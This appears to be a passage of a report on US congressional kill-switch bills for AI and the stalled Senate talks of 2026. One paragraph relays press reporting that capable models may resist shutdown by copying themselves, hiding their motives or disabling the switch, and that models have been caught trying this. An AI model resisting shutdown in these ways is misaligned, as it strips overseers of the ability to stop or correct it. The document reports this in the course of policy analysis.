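The two bills differ most clearly when a company and the government disagree. Under Kennedy's bill, the company decides. It knows its model best and can act fastest, but it loses money whenever it turns the model off and may be slow to admit that something has gone wrong. The Lieu–Moran bill lets an official overrule the company, but the official would depend on others for technical information and might misuse the power for political ends. Foreign governments were already growing wary of Washington's apparent control over American models used around the world.

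Neither arrangement guarantees that the switch will work. Semafor noted in July that capable models may anticipate a shutdown and resist it by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that models had already been caught trying all three. The Lieu–Moran list of triggers partly addresses this by making an attempt to evade shutdown grounds for an order, but the order may come too late if the model has already copied itself elsewhere.

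The idea of a kill switch predates the OpenAI incident. California's legislature passed a kill switch requirement in SB 1047, a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Two AI bills that Newsom later signed left out the requirement, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Lieu renewed the call for a federal requirement after the Anthropic researcher resigned.

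### The talks stop

In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, their second joint article on the subject, Everett and Gold (2026) reported on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election. Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed this. Cruz said he wanted to move forward, but "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. He added that he was "frustrated by that."

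Cruz and Klobuchar's announcement that their bill was stuck is stronger evidence than the forecasts of two weeks earlier, because Cruz decided what his committee would mark up and neither senator had anything obvious to gain from the announcement. Cruz had anticipated the problem on September 15, when he said his committee was working hard on a possible markup but that the question was "do we get bipartisan agreement?"

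Gold's sources had expected the senators to introduce the bill in mid-September. At the end of the month, Everett and Gold wrote that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce one before the election. The disagreement was therefore delaying even the bill's introduction, which requires no vote.

In the lame-duck session, the bill would have to compete with the defense bill and other postponed work, and it would still need a markup first. The sponsors could try to save time by attaching it to the defense bill, as supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to do in 2025, but they would need an agreed text for that too.

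### AI coverage in October

With the bill stuck, some Democrats turned to the White House's voluntary framework for AI security. IAPP reported in September that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right had asked the White House to release information about it. Gold (2026) reported on October 6 that Democrats were still pressing for answers, in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, an article without Everett's byline. As with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the administration had preferred a voluntary arrangement to a law, but in this case outsiders could not check what the companies had agreed to.

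Everett's next article on AI was about jobs. On October 7, *Gallego rolls out ambitious plan to insulate workers against AI* (Everett, 2026) covered a plan by Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Gallego discussed the plan with Semafor but would not say how he would handle the 2028 presidential election.
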